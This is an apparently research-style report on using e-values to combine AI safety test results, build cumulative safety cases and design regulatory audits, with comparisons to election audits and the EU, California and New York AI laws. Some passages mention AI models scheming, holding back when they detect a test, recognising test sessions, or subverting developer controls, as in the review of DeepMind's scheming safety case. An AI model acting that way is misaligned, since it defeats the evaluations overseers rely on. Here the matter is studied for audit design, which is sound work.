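Combining reports that already exist is riskier than planning ahead. The analyst would have to choose the bets and decide which reports to include without being influenced by the results, many of which are public. The BCG collaboration avoided this problem. Outside reviewers assessed each trial's quality, and a steering committee then decided whether to include it before anyone in the discussion knew its results. The statistician who received the data stayed out of the discussion.

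To take part in a similar collaboration, each AI evaluator would have to release:

- a plan registered before testing, with the null hypothesis, the bet and the rule for combining results;
- the exact model version, provider, dates, safeguards, settings, instructions and scoring code;
- the method for drawing prompts, with an identifier for each prompt so that others can find overlaps;
- the score for every attempt at every item, in order, with the judge's decision and any human label;
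- a list of all runs, including failed and abandoned ones, with the reason for excluding any of them.

Evaluators who need to keep their prompts secret could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, which would let others detect identical prompts but not reworded ones. An evaluator's total numbers of passes and failures are alone enough to calculate the e-value for a bet fixed in advance, provided each prompt was a separate random draw and the model answered it once. If the model attempts each task ten times, the totals aren't enough, because ten failures on one task are much weaker evidence about a pool of tasks than one failure on each of ten tasks.

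## Can e-values support a cumulative safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now also write safety cases for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their AI safety frameworks.

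*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a developer claims that a coding assistant doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of leaking customers' data. The developer might split this into smaller claims: that the assistant leaks data in fewer than 1% of sessions, that a monitor catches at least 90% of the leaks, and that staff can stop a leak before it does serious damage. Each needs its own evidence. The case is cumulative if developers and auditors keep adding to that evidence, for example after every month of use.

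### Claims that can take an e-value

An e-value can support a claim that states a rate and comes with a sampling plan. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of a claim that the system responds safely with probability at least 0.99 to prompts drawn from a defined harm-eliciting distribution. The plan must specify where the prompts come from, what counts as a failure, and which version and settings the auditor tests.

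In the coding example, the claim that leaks occur in fewer than 1% of sessions fits this form. So does the claim about the monitor, if auditors can draw leaks at random from a defined collection and count how many the monitor catches. The claim about stopping leaks in time doesn't fit, because it depends on how much damage a leak can do, which isn't a rate.

Lee and colleagues list statistical reasoning as one of five kinds of reasoning that a safety case can use, alongside deduction, induction, inference to the best explanation and analogy. They also note that developers often argue by comparison, claiming that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. An auditor can test such a claim by running both systems on the same cases and betting on the difference, much as in the fairness audits.

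### How many clean trials a claim needs

To certify that the assistant leaks data in fewer than 1% of sessions, the auditor takes "at least 1%" as the null hypothesis and bets on a lower rate, say 0.1%. Each clean trial multiplies the auditor's money by 0.999/0.990, or about 1.009, so 332 clean trials in a row bring it from 1 to 20. A leak multiplies the money by 0.001/0.010 = 0.1, and the auditor needs about 254 more clean trials to make up the loss.

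An ordinary test of fixed size needs only 299 clean trials, because a system that fails on 1% of trials has just under a 5% chance of passing 299 in a row. The auditor can match this by betting that the assistant never leaks data. Each clean trial then multiplies the money by 1/0.99, but a single leak permanently reduces it to zero.

| Bet against a 1% failure rate | Clean trials needed with no failures | Clean trials needed with one failure |
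|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | Can never reach 20 |
| 0.1% | 332 | 586 |
| 0.5% | 595 | 733 |

A single failure rules out certification under the fixed-size test, as it does with the bet on zero. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The auditor could plan a test of 473 trials that allows one failure, but can't switch to that plan after seeing a failure in the first 299. If they did, the chance of certifying a system that fails on exactly 1% of trials would rise to 7.6%. With the bet on 0.1%, the auditor can keep testing after a failure, and the e-value typically reaches 20 after about 445 trials.

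But if the true rate is above about 0.39%, that bet tends to shrink the e-value. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found that certifying a team of AI agents took 14.6 tasks on average with the best bet they tried and 403.9 with the worst.

Ruling out lower failure rates takes far more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 2,995 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% and 299,572 to rule out 0.001%. The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's comparison has 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out even 0.1%.

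Cumulative evidence can close a gap of this size. Suppose an auditor runs 300 fresh trials a month, sees no failures, and bets on a failure rate of 0.01% against a limit of 0.1%. Each month multiplies the e-value by 1.31, so it reaches 20 during the twelfth month. Different auditors could run the trials in different months, as long as the model stayed the same all year.

For a limit of one in a million, the auditor needs about 3.0 million clean trials when betting on a failure rate of zero, or 3.3 million when betting on a rate of one in ten million. With the second bet, a single failure means the auditor needs another 2.6 million clean trials. At 300 trials a month, three million would take over 800 years. Automated testing is much faster, but each trial has to provide separate evidence. Kaur estimates that if prompts come in families of 25 variants, with a correlation of 0.1 between results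 in a family, 100 prompts provide only about as much evidence as 29 independent ones.

The threshold of 20 is a choice too. Kaur derives a threshold from how bad each kind of error would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the evidence should favour safety by a factor of 100. The bet on 0.1% against a 1% limit reaches that factor after 509 clean trials.

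### Small numbers of skilled attempts

A few trials can be strong evidence if each would probably expose the problem. Suppose a team of experts tries to make a model help with a cyberattack, using a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time on models known to have the ability. The null hypothesis is that it succeeds at least 90% of the time on the new model. If the auditor bets on a success rate of 10%, each failed attempt multiplies the e-value by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so two failed attempts raise it from 1 to 81.

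The 90% has to come from measurements on reference models. Kaur reports that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. The figure is also too high for a model that holds back when it detects signs of a test. The whole campaign counts as one trial. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, counting them as 100 trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

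### A certificate can outlive the safety it certified

Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for relying on tests made around the time of deployment. In established safety engineering, a safety case covers a system's whole life, from the first design decisions to decommissioning. Auditors can use an e-process to keep adding evidence after deployment.

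But an e-process can also leave an old certificate in force. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' software, a system stays certified once its e-process has reached 20. When they fed a certified system 340 failures in a row, it remained certified. This is mathematically correct, since the 5% limit applies to the chance of ever reaching 20 by mistake. But the null hypothesis is that the system was unsafe on every trial, so rejecting it shows only that the system was safe at some point. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) makes the missing assumption explicit in its theorem against false certification, which requires that a setting that has become safe stay safe within each period the theorem covers.

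Someone who maintains a safety case over several years therefore needs a second, opposite bet that the failure rate has risen above the limit. If that bet reaches its own threshold, the developer should withdraw the certificate, however much safety evidence came before.

### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Developers can fix the failures they find in testing, so a safety case also has to deal with the ones they haven't found. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to limit the chance that the next session will produce a new kind of failure. If the limit is 10%, a moderate bet multiplies the money by 1.05 after a session with no new kind of failure and by 0.55 after a session with one.

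At the start of testing, almost every failure is new, so the null hypothesis may well be true and the bet loses money. As the list of known failures grows, the chance of seeing a new kind falls, and the bet eventually starts to make money. To limit the early losses, Li and colleagues divide the starting dollar among bets that begin at different times. The chance of a new kind can't go back up, because known failures stay on the list. The certificate therefore stays true as long as the system and its use don't change.

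Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which they sorted into 538 kinds of failure. The chance of a new kind of failure began at about 15%, and it took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it had fallen below 10%. Another version used an imperfect automatic labeller and checked a random share of its labels. It needed only 896 checked labels, but 8,943 sessions.

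A 10% limit is still high for a product with millions of users. The method also counts a typing error and a deleted database equally, as one new failure each. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in testing could do unlimited damage.

### From separate claims to the whole case

A decision-maker wants to know how much confidence to place in the main claim, which rests on all the others. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate that confidence with Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. Assessors first build an argument in which every step follows logically. They then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the link between them. Finally, they record the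 remaining doubts and can give a probability to each claim at the bottom of the argument.

Assurance 2.0 can combine these probabilities either by multiplying them, which assumes that the claims are independent, or by adding up the doubts, which is safe under any dependence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied both methods to a small, seven-component part of a safety case about cyber misuse. To be 95% confident in the result, they needed 99.3% confidence in every component, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. They thought this would be very hard to achieve, and a full safety case has many more components.

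Practitioners are also sceptical. In a survey that Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 respondents had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the totals only to compare versions of an argument or find its weak points.

Under the minimum rule, auditors can certify seven claims together once each has an e-value of 20. This limits how often they certify a case that contains a false claim, but it doesn't make the whole case 95% probable. Suppose the claims are independent, each starts at even odds, and each e-value is a likelihood ratio of 20. Each claim is then 95.2% probable, but the chance that all seven are true is only 71%. To raise that chance to 95%, each e-value would have to be about 136.

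Developers can also go wrong by multiplying failure rates. Suppose one AI agent writes code and another reviews it, and each makes a mistake on 10% of tasks. If their mistakes were independent, both would fail on only 1% of tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of agents on thousands of tasks and found that when both used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. With that much overlap, both agents in the example would fail on about 9.5% of tasks. A developer can instead test the complete system and bet on its overall results, which requires no assumption about how the parts fail together.

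### What happened when reviewers weighed a real case

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published an assessment of a Google DeepMind safety case. In the safety case, Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It argues that a model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm. Google DeepMind tested for both and concluded that the model fell short.

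*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally by comparing how probable it was under competing hypotheses, as in a likelihood ratio. The exercise helped them think through the evidence, but they found its outputs "not directly useful" and left the numbers out of their main findings.

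Their reasons were that the likelihoods were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over to real use.

E-values could help with the first two problems, but only for claims about rates. An auditor could test the claim that the model succeeds on fewer than 5% of tasks from a defined pool without guessing any likelihoods, and could average e-values from overlapping sets of tasks. The third problem, generalizing from test tasks to deployment, would remain. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. More trials on the same tasks would strengthen only the claim about those tasks.

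Some of the review's most important findings concerned the case's assumptions and definitions rather than its test results. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues questioned whether severe harm requires stealth, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers. They also noted that the case never defined "severe harm". Even an e-value of a million on the stealth tests would not have resolved either objection.

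### Getting a probability for the claim

Conservative Bayesian inference, unlike an e-value, gives a probability that the claim is true, if the assessor is willing to state some prior beliefs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the method addresses the common difficulty of finding a prior that captures all of an assessor's beliefs and nothing more. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the method reports the least favourable result across all prior distributions that fit them.

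Suppose an assessor has reviewed the coding assistant's design and is 50% confident that its failure rate is at most 0.1%. For the claim that the rate is below 1%, the least favourable prior puts half the probability at exactly 0.1% and the other half just above 1%. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the claim are

(0.999/0.990)ⁿ,

which is also the e-value from the bet on 0.1%. After 332 clean trials, the claim is therefore at least 95% probable. If the assessor had started with only 10% confidence, it would be at least 69% probable.

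In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) also use the method to calculate the lowest possible probability that a system will complete a given number of future trials without failing. In the example with 50% confidence, the probability of no failures in the next 100 trials is at least 84%.

These results depend heavily on what the assessor is willing to state beforehand. An assessor who says only "I'm 50% confident that the rate is below 1%" can't learn anything from clean trials. The least favourable prior puts half the probability just below 1% and half just above, and clean trials are about equally likely under both, so the guaranteed probability that the rate is below 1% stays at 50%. After one failure, the least favourable prior instead puts the confident half at exactly zero, which the failure rules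 out, and the guaranteed probability drops to zero. To prevent this, the assessor has to give more detail, such as the probability that the rate is between 0.01% and 0.1%.

Salako and Muhammad also assume that trials are independent and have the same chance of failure, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from this assumption changed the results substantially. The e-value requires a weaker assumption, that an unsafe system has at least a 1% chance of failing on each trial, given everything that came before.

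The two methods work well together. The auditor can publish the e-value and the bet, and each regulator can combine them with its own prior beliefs. If the auditor publishes only a posterior probability, every regulator has to rely on the auditor's prior.

### Where e-values belong in the argument

E-values are most useful at the bottom of a safety case, for claims about failures common enough to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers who want to show a particular probability should state it in the claim and argue for it directly, instead of attaching a confidence score to the finished argument. For example, a developer might claim that "the assistant leaks data in fewer than 1% of sessions like last month's." The e-value for this claim should appear beside it in the case and can grow as new sessions come in.

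The e-value shouldn't become part of a score for the whole case. Design reviews and staff interviews don't have e-values, and Kaur leaves open how to combine test results with such different kinds of evidence. A large e-value also can't make up for a defeater. If auditors discover that the model recognised the test sessions, for example, they have as much reason to doubt an e-value of 20 million as one of 20.

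E-values don't help with other parts of the safety case, including the search for possible harms, the decision that a 1% leak rate is acceptable, and the evidence that staff would act on an alarm. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development. A test flight without a crash is only one step in that argument.

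Rare catastrophes are the hardest case because they matter most and trials without failures provide the least evidence about them. Kaur recommends that when a harm is probably too rare for any feasible test to detect, developers say so openly and name the other evidence they are relying on.

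## Are e-values suitable for regulatory AI audits?

E-values suit a regulatory audit when the law sets a numerical limit, auditors can sample from a defined set of cases, and someone can check what happened in each case. US election officials already run audits that meet all three conditions. Current AI laws require testing but let companies set most of the limits, and the outside assessors with the deepest access can't publish everything they find.

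### What the law requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This is close to requiring a null hypothesis, but the provider chooses the metric and the threshold. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and Article 72 requires them to keep collecting performance data after the system goes on the market. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers may assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

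Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them with standardised protocols, including adversarial testing (Article 55). The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 define tiers of risk and decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Evaluations under the code should be valid and reproducible, but it doesn't specify a sample size or false-alarm rate.

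California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, in which they set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a new model, they must also disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, though the law does not require them to involve any. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours.

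None of these laws sets a maximum failure rate, an error rate for audits or a rule for combining audits. The numbers in the laws mostly determine which companies are covered, how soon a company must report and how large a fine can be.

Discrimination law comes closer. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the four-fifths rule as a fairness standard already written by regulators. Under this rule, which US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is below four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

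An auditor could turn the rule into a bet by repeatedly drawing one past applicant from each group. If A is 1 when the employer selected the applicant from the more successful group and 0 otherwise, and B is the same for the other group, the betting factor is

1 + 0.25 × (0.8A − B).

If the second group's selection rate is at least four fifths of the first's, the e-value averages at most 1. If the employer selects 50% of the first group and 30% of the second, the e-value typically reaches 20, the threshold for α = 5%, after about 230 pairs. The auditor has to choose α because the four-fifths rule doesn't specify one.

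New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the ratio between groups' selection rates. The law sets no limit on this ratio, so no value counts as a failure.

### What assessors can see and publish

In autumn 2026, two developers gave outside assessors more access than these laws require. One was Anthropic, whose *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. However, Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

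Anthropic had more control under earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither.

Redactions mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

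A UK parliamentary committee then asked for the full version. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

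OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one agreement. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

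Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

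Critics told NPR that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

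### How to count a withheld result

Withholding audit results matters most for combining e-values when the decision to withhold can depend on the result. Transluce's restriction on internal-only models covers all results for those models, good or bad, so it leaves a gap in the record but doesn't favour one verdict. Requests to redact a finished report are riskier because the company has already read the results. Apollo's terms forbid the worst of these redactions, but outsiders still can't check the reason for each one.

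A combination rule can prevent withheld results from raising the false-alarm rate. If everyone agrees beforehand to multiply (1 + E)/2 instead of E, as in the earlier safeguard against e-values of zero, a reader can count each missing result as 1/2, the lowest possible value, without overstating the evidence. This holds whatever the reason for withholding the result.

For example, two auditors might each test 200 prompts against the 5% limit and find 18 and 19 failures, for e-values of 14 and 29, while the developer withholds a third auditor's result. The reader counts the missing e-value as zero, averages each of the three with 1 to get 7.5, 15 and 1/2, and multiplies these to get over 50, which is enough to reject. Multiplying the e-values directly would give zero because of the missing result.

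This method gives weaker evidence when nobody withholds results. The three audits with e-values of 3.1, 5.0 and 1.8 would combine to about 8.5 instead of 27.6. The method also needs a public list of all audits, because readers otherwise can't count the missing results.

Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. A refusal like this doesn't bias the e-values from other audits, but it leaves one fewer audit to combine.

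Even with better access and fewer redactions, auditors would lack a hypothesis to test. One claim Apollo will assess is that models haven't tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. No random sample could prove this, although one confirmed attempt would refute it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

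### The precedent in election audits

A risk-limiting audit checks an election result against a random sample of paper ballots. The null hypothesis is that the reported outcome is wrong, meaning that a full hand count would show a different winner. Officials keep drawing ballots until they can reject this hypothesis. If they can't, they count every ballot by hand. The "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome, so it plays the role of α. Colorado requires these audits by law and in 2017 became the first state to run them statewide.

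*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes a standard method for auditing elections that amounts to a bet. Suppose officials report that a candidate won a two-way race with 55% of the vote. Each sampled ballot for the reported winner multiplies the bettor's money by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. The average factor is 1 if the race was really a tie, and lower if the reported winner lost. If the reported result is right, it typically takes about 600 ballots to multiply the starting money by 20, however many people voted.

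Contests with more than two candidates need several such bets. In *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (2020), Philip Stark breaks the outcome into assertions, such as "the winner got more votes than candidate B". Because auditors must confirm all of them, they can test each at the full risk limit. For the same reason, the minimum of several e-values is enough to certify every setting at once.

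#### Combining counties

In election audits, counties often sample their ballots separately. The overall winner can lose some counties, so confirming the outcome doesn't require confirming a win in each one. But a false result could arise in many ways, such as from a large error in one county or smaller errors in several. Spertus and Stark (2022), in *Sweeter than SUITE*, therefore test every possible division of the error among the counties. For each division, they combine the counties' evidence, for example by multiplying e-values. They confirm the outcome only if the evidence against every division is strong enough.

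Suppose county A cast 60% of the votes and reported 60% for the winner, while county B cast 40% and reported 45%. The winner's reported share is then 54%. Auditors draw 500 ballots at random in each county and find exactly the reported shares. The table shows three of the ways the race could really have been a tie.

| True share in county A | True share in county B | Product of the two e-values |
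|---|---|---|
| 53.3% | 45.0% | 90 |
| 55.4% | 42.0% | 23 |
| 60.0% | 35.0% | 40,000 |

The division in the middle row is the hardest to rule out because it gives the smallest product. That product, 23, is the e-value for the whole election, so the auditors can confirm the outcome at a risk limit of 5%.

A regulator could use the same calculation for a limit on a system's overall failure rate when different auditors sample medical, legal and financial questions. Unlike the method of betting in rounds, it doesn't require the auditors to coordinate when they draw their prompts.

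#### What AI audits lack

Election auditors work from a complete list of ballots, which don't change after the election or in response to being sampled. Anyone can see whom the voter chose on a paper ballot, apart from a few doubtful marks. The law defines the right answer as the result of a full count, so officials can conduct one when the sample is inconclusive.

AI audits usually lack all of this. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the right answers may arrive late or never and that safety often has no definition beyond "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". Real use keeps changing, and nobody can count every possible prompt. The system itself may change too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model miss risks that arise earlier, while the company is training it or using it internally.

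An audit can fail even with good data if people dispute the definition of fairness it uses. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that the software met a different standard, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group. An e-value could have measured the evidence against either claim, but it couldn't have determined which standard should matter to the courts.

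An audit of past decisions is the kind of AI audit most like an election audit. An employer's hiring decisions from last year are a finite list, and nobody can change how the software behaved in them. If the records show every applicant's group and result, the auditor can calculate the selection rates without sampling. Sampling becomes useful when checking each case takes work, such as finding out whether an applicant the software rejected met the job's requirements.

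### Who has to prove what

The choice between "within the limit" and "over the limit" as the null hypothesis decides who loses when the evidence is weak.

Suppose an auditor tests 100 prompts against a 5% limit and finds three failures. The bet that the system fails on 10% of prompts gives an e-value of 0.04, and the bet that it fails on only 2% gives 1.3. Both are far below the threshold of 20, so the system stays on the market if the regulator has to prove a violation, but not if the developer has to prove safety.

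Who bears the burden of proof also affects the developer's incentives. If the developer is presumed compliant, it gains from short audits, refused access and redactions, because these make it harder to collect evidence. If it has to prove safety, it gains from more testing and fuller disclosure, but also from lenient judges and leaked questions.

Election law requires evidence that the reported result is correct, and drug law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must be able to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks, but the Commission has to establish a violation before it can fine the developer of a general-purpose model. In California, the attorney general has to bring a case.

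A regulator could reasonably use both nulls for different decisions. It would require evidence of safety before allowing a system into a sensitive market, and evidence of a violation before imposing a fine. If neither e-value reached 20, the regulator would not grant permission or impose a fine, but it could order more tests.

### Making bad products unprofitable to submit

A 5% error rate can be too high when approval is valuable. Suppose an audit costs a developer $1 million and approval is worth $100 million. A developer who knows that its product is unsafe still has up to a 5% chance of passing. That chance is worth up to $5 million, so submitting the product can bring an expected profit of up to $4 million.

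Bates, Jordan, Sklar and Soloff (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, ask how a regulator can remove this incentive when the company knows more about its product than the regulator does. They propose that the company stake the fee on a bet of its choice against the claim that its product is bad, and receive a licence whose value depends on the result. They prove that a company with a bad product can never expect a profit if and only if every payoff on offer is at most the fee multiplied by an e-value.

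In the example, with a $1 million fee, an e-value of 20 would permit a limited release worth at most $20 million. Full approval, worth $100 million, would require an e-value of 100. An unsafe product's e-value averages at most 1, so its licence is worth, on average, no more than the $1 million fee.

Letting the company choose the bet is useful because the company knows the most about its product. A company that is sure its system almost never fails can bet heavily on that. The rule also works when companies try again, since each attempt costs at least as much as a company can expect to win with a bad product. But the rule doesn't limit how many bad products are approved. If 1,000 companies submitted unsafe systems anyway, about ten could still win full approval.

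To apply the theory to AI, the regulator must know roughly what a licence is worth and be able to limit that value, for example by capping revenue or the number of users. But it has little control over a developer that profits from using a model internally and never asks for a licence. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, which may be far greater than the developer's profit.

### Choosing the penalty after seeing the evidence

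Regulators often decide on a penalty only after they know how bad the results are. Under the AI Act, a fine for the developer of a general-purpose model can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the amount depends on the gravity of the violation. An ordinary test's error guarantee holds only for a significance level α chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a level chosen after the results to suit the penalty.

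Suppose a wrongful penalty may cost a compliant provider one unit on average. A penalty costing 20 units is then acceptable at α = 5%, one costing 100 units at 1%, and one costing 1,000 units at 0.1%. Each is fine if the regulator commits to it beforehand. If the regulator looks at the p-value first and imposes the harshest penalty it seems to justify, the average cost to a compliant provider is

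20 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.009 + 1,000 × 0.001 = 2.7 units,

almost three times the permitted amount. Adding more levels of penalty would raise it further.

*Beyond Neyman–Pearson* (Grünwald, 2024) shows that e-values solve this problem. The regulator may choose any penalty whose cost is no greater than the e-value. For a compliant provider, the e-value averages at most 1, so the cost of the penalty does too, even if the regulator devises the penalty after reading the results. With 20 failures in 200 prompts, the e-value of 62 would justify a corrective order costing 20 units but not a product withdrawal costing 200.

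Koning's reading of e-values as rejections at level 1/e builds on this result. The guarantee holds on average over all the decisions the regulator might have made. Among compliant providers for whom the regulator picks the 1% level after seeing the data, far more than 1% may face a wrongful rejection, because the data led to that choice.

The regulator also has to fix the unit of cost beforehand and estimate what each penalty would cost. A provider could dispute both, but would at least do so before anyone knew the results.

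### A workable protocol

A regulator could put these pieces together as follows.

1. **Publish the claim.** The regulator names the system version and safeguards, the pool of cases, the definition of failure, the limit, the null hypothesis and α. It does this separately for accusing and for certifying.
2. **Lodge the bets.** Each auditor files the formula for its bet, with working code, before drawing any prompts. The formula may adjust the bet in response to earlier results.
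3. **Register every audit.** An audit enters a public register when it begins. If the auditor abandons it, the e-value at that point still counts, and if nobody reports one, readers count the audit at its lowest possible value.
4. **Draw fresh prompts.** Auditors sample prompts after the developer has fixed the version. Colorado officials roll ten-sided dice in public to choose the starting number for their random draws, and AI auditors could do the same. Humans check a random subsample of the judge's decisions.
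5. **Release running results.** Auditors update the e-value before anyone who has seen new answers can stop the audit. A developer that hosts the test can see failures in its own logs, so every answer the system has given must count before access ends.
6. **Fix the combination rule.** For separate prompts, the rule could be the product of (1 + E)/2. If auditors may share prompts, they should use an average over a fixed number of registered audits.

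Most of this record needn't reveal trade secrets. A running e-value that tests a model against a safety limit is a single number, and it discloses much less than the training details a developer would want to protect. If the test measures capabilities, the e-value could still reveal something about the model's abilities, so developers may resist disclosing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A register could require the same statement for each audit.

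The register needs to be required by law, or at least by every access agreement. Transluce's right to list refused requests is a useful start, but it covers only one assessor at one company.

### Objections to the protocol

Using e-values need not make an audit more expensive. An ordinary test is more powerful for one audit of fixed size, but a sequential e-value test can stop early. A regulator who wants a 90% chance of catching a system that fails on 10% of prompts would need about 230 prompts with the ordinary test. The sequential test stops after about 160 on average, although roughly one audit in eight takes more than 300. Human checking and secure access cost more than the prompts, and any serious audit needs both.

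An assessor that depends on a developer's money may also be reluctant to displease the developer. Transluce avoids this problem by taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. A regulator could instead collect fees from developers and assign the auditors itself.

A developer that sees the e-value approaching 20 could withdraw the model and release a nearly identical one, hoping to reset the e-value to 1. The regulator can prevent this by testing the claim that every version stayed within the limit during the year, so that evidence carries over from one version to the next.

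In a certification scheme, a developer could submit one slightly altered unsafe version after another until one passes. If each version has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 independent attempts would pass 64% of the time. To prevent this, the regulator can raise the e-value threshold with each attempt. A threshold of 20 × k × (k + 1) for attempt k, which gives 40, 120 and 240 for the first three, keeps the total chance of a false certificate at or below 5% however often the developer tries. These thresholds divide the 5% among the attempts, just as it is divided among the tests in monthly monitoring.

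The protocol can't stop a model from recognising a test, so regulators should refuse a certificate if they can't also get evidence from real use.

**Courts are more used to p-values.** US courts have weighed statistical significance in discrimination cases since the 1970s. Ramdas and Wang concede that the e-value isn't a "household concept" and that statisticians often know little beyond its definition. An expert witness can still convert an e-value of 27.6 to a p-value of 0.036 and explain that at most 3.6% of compliant systems would ever produce evidence this strong.

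Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, US federal judges must consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence. E-values do well on this criterion when the auditor stopped early or several audits followed one another, because an ordinary p-value may then have no known error rate. Judges also consider whether experts generally accept the method, which puts newer methods like e-values at a disadvantage.

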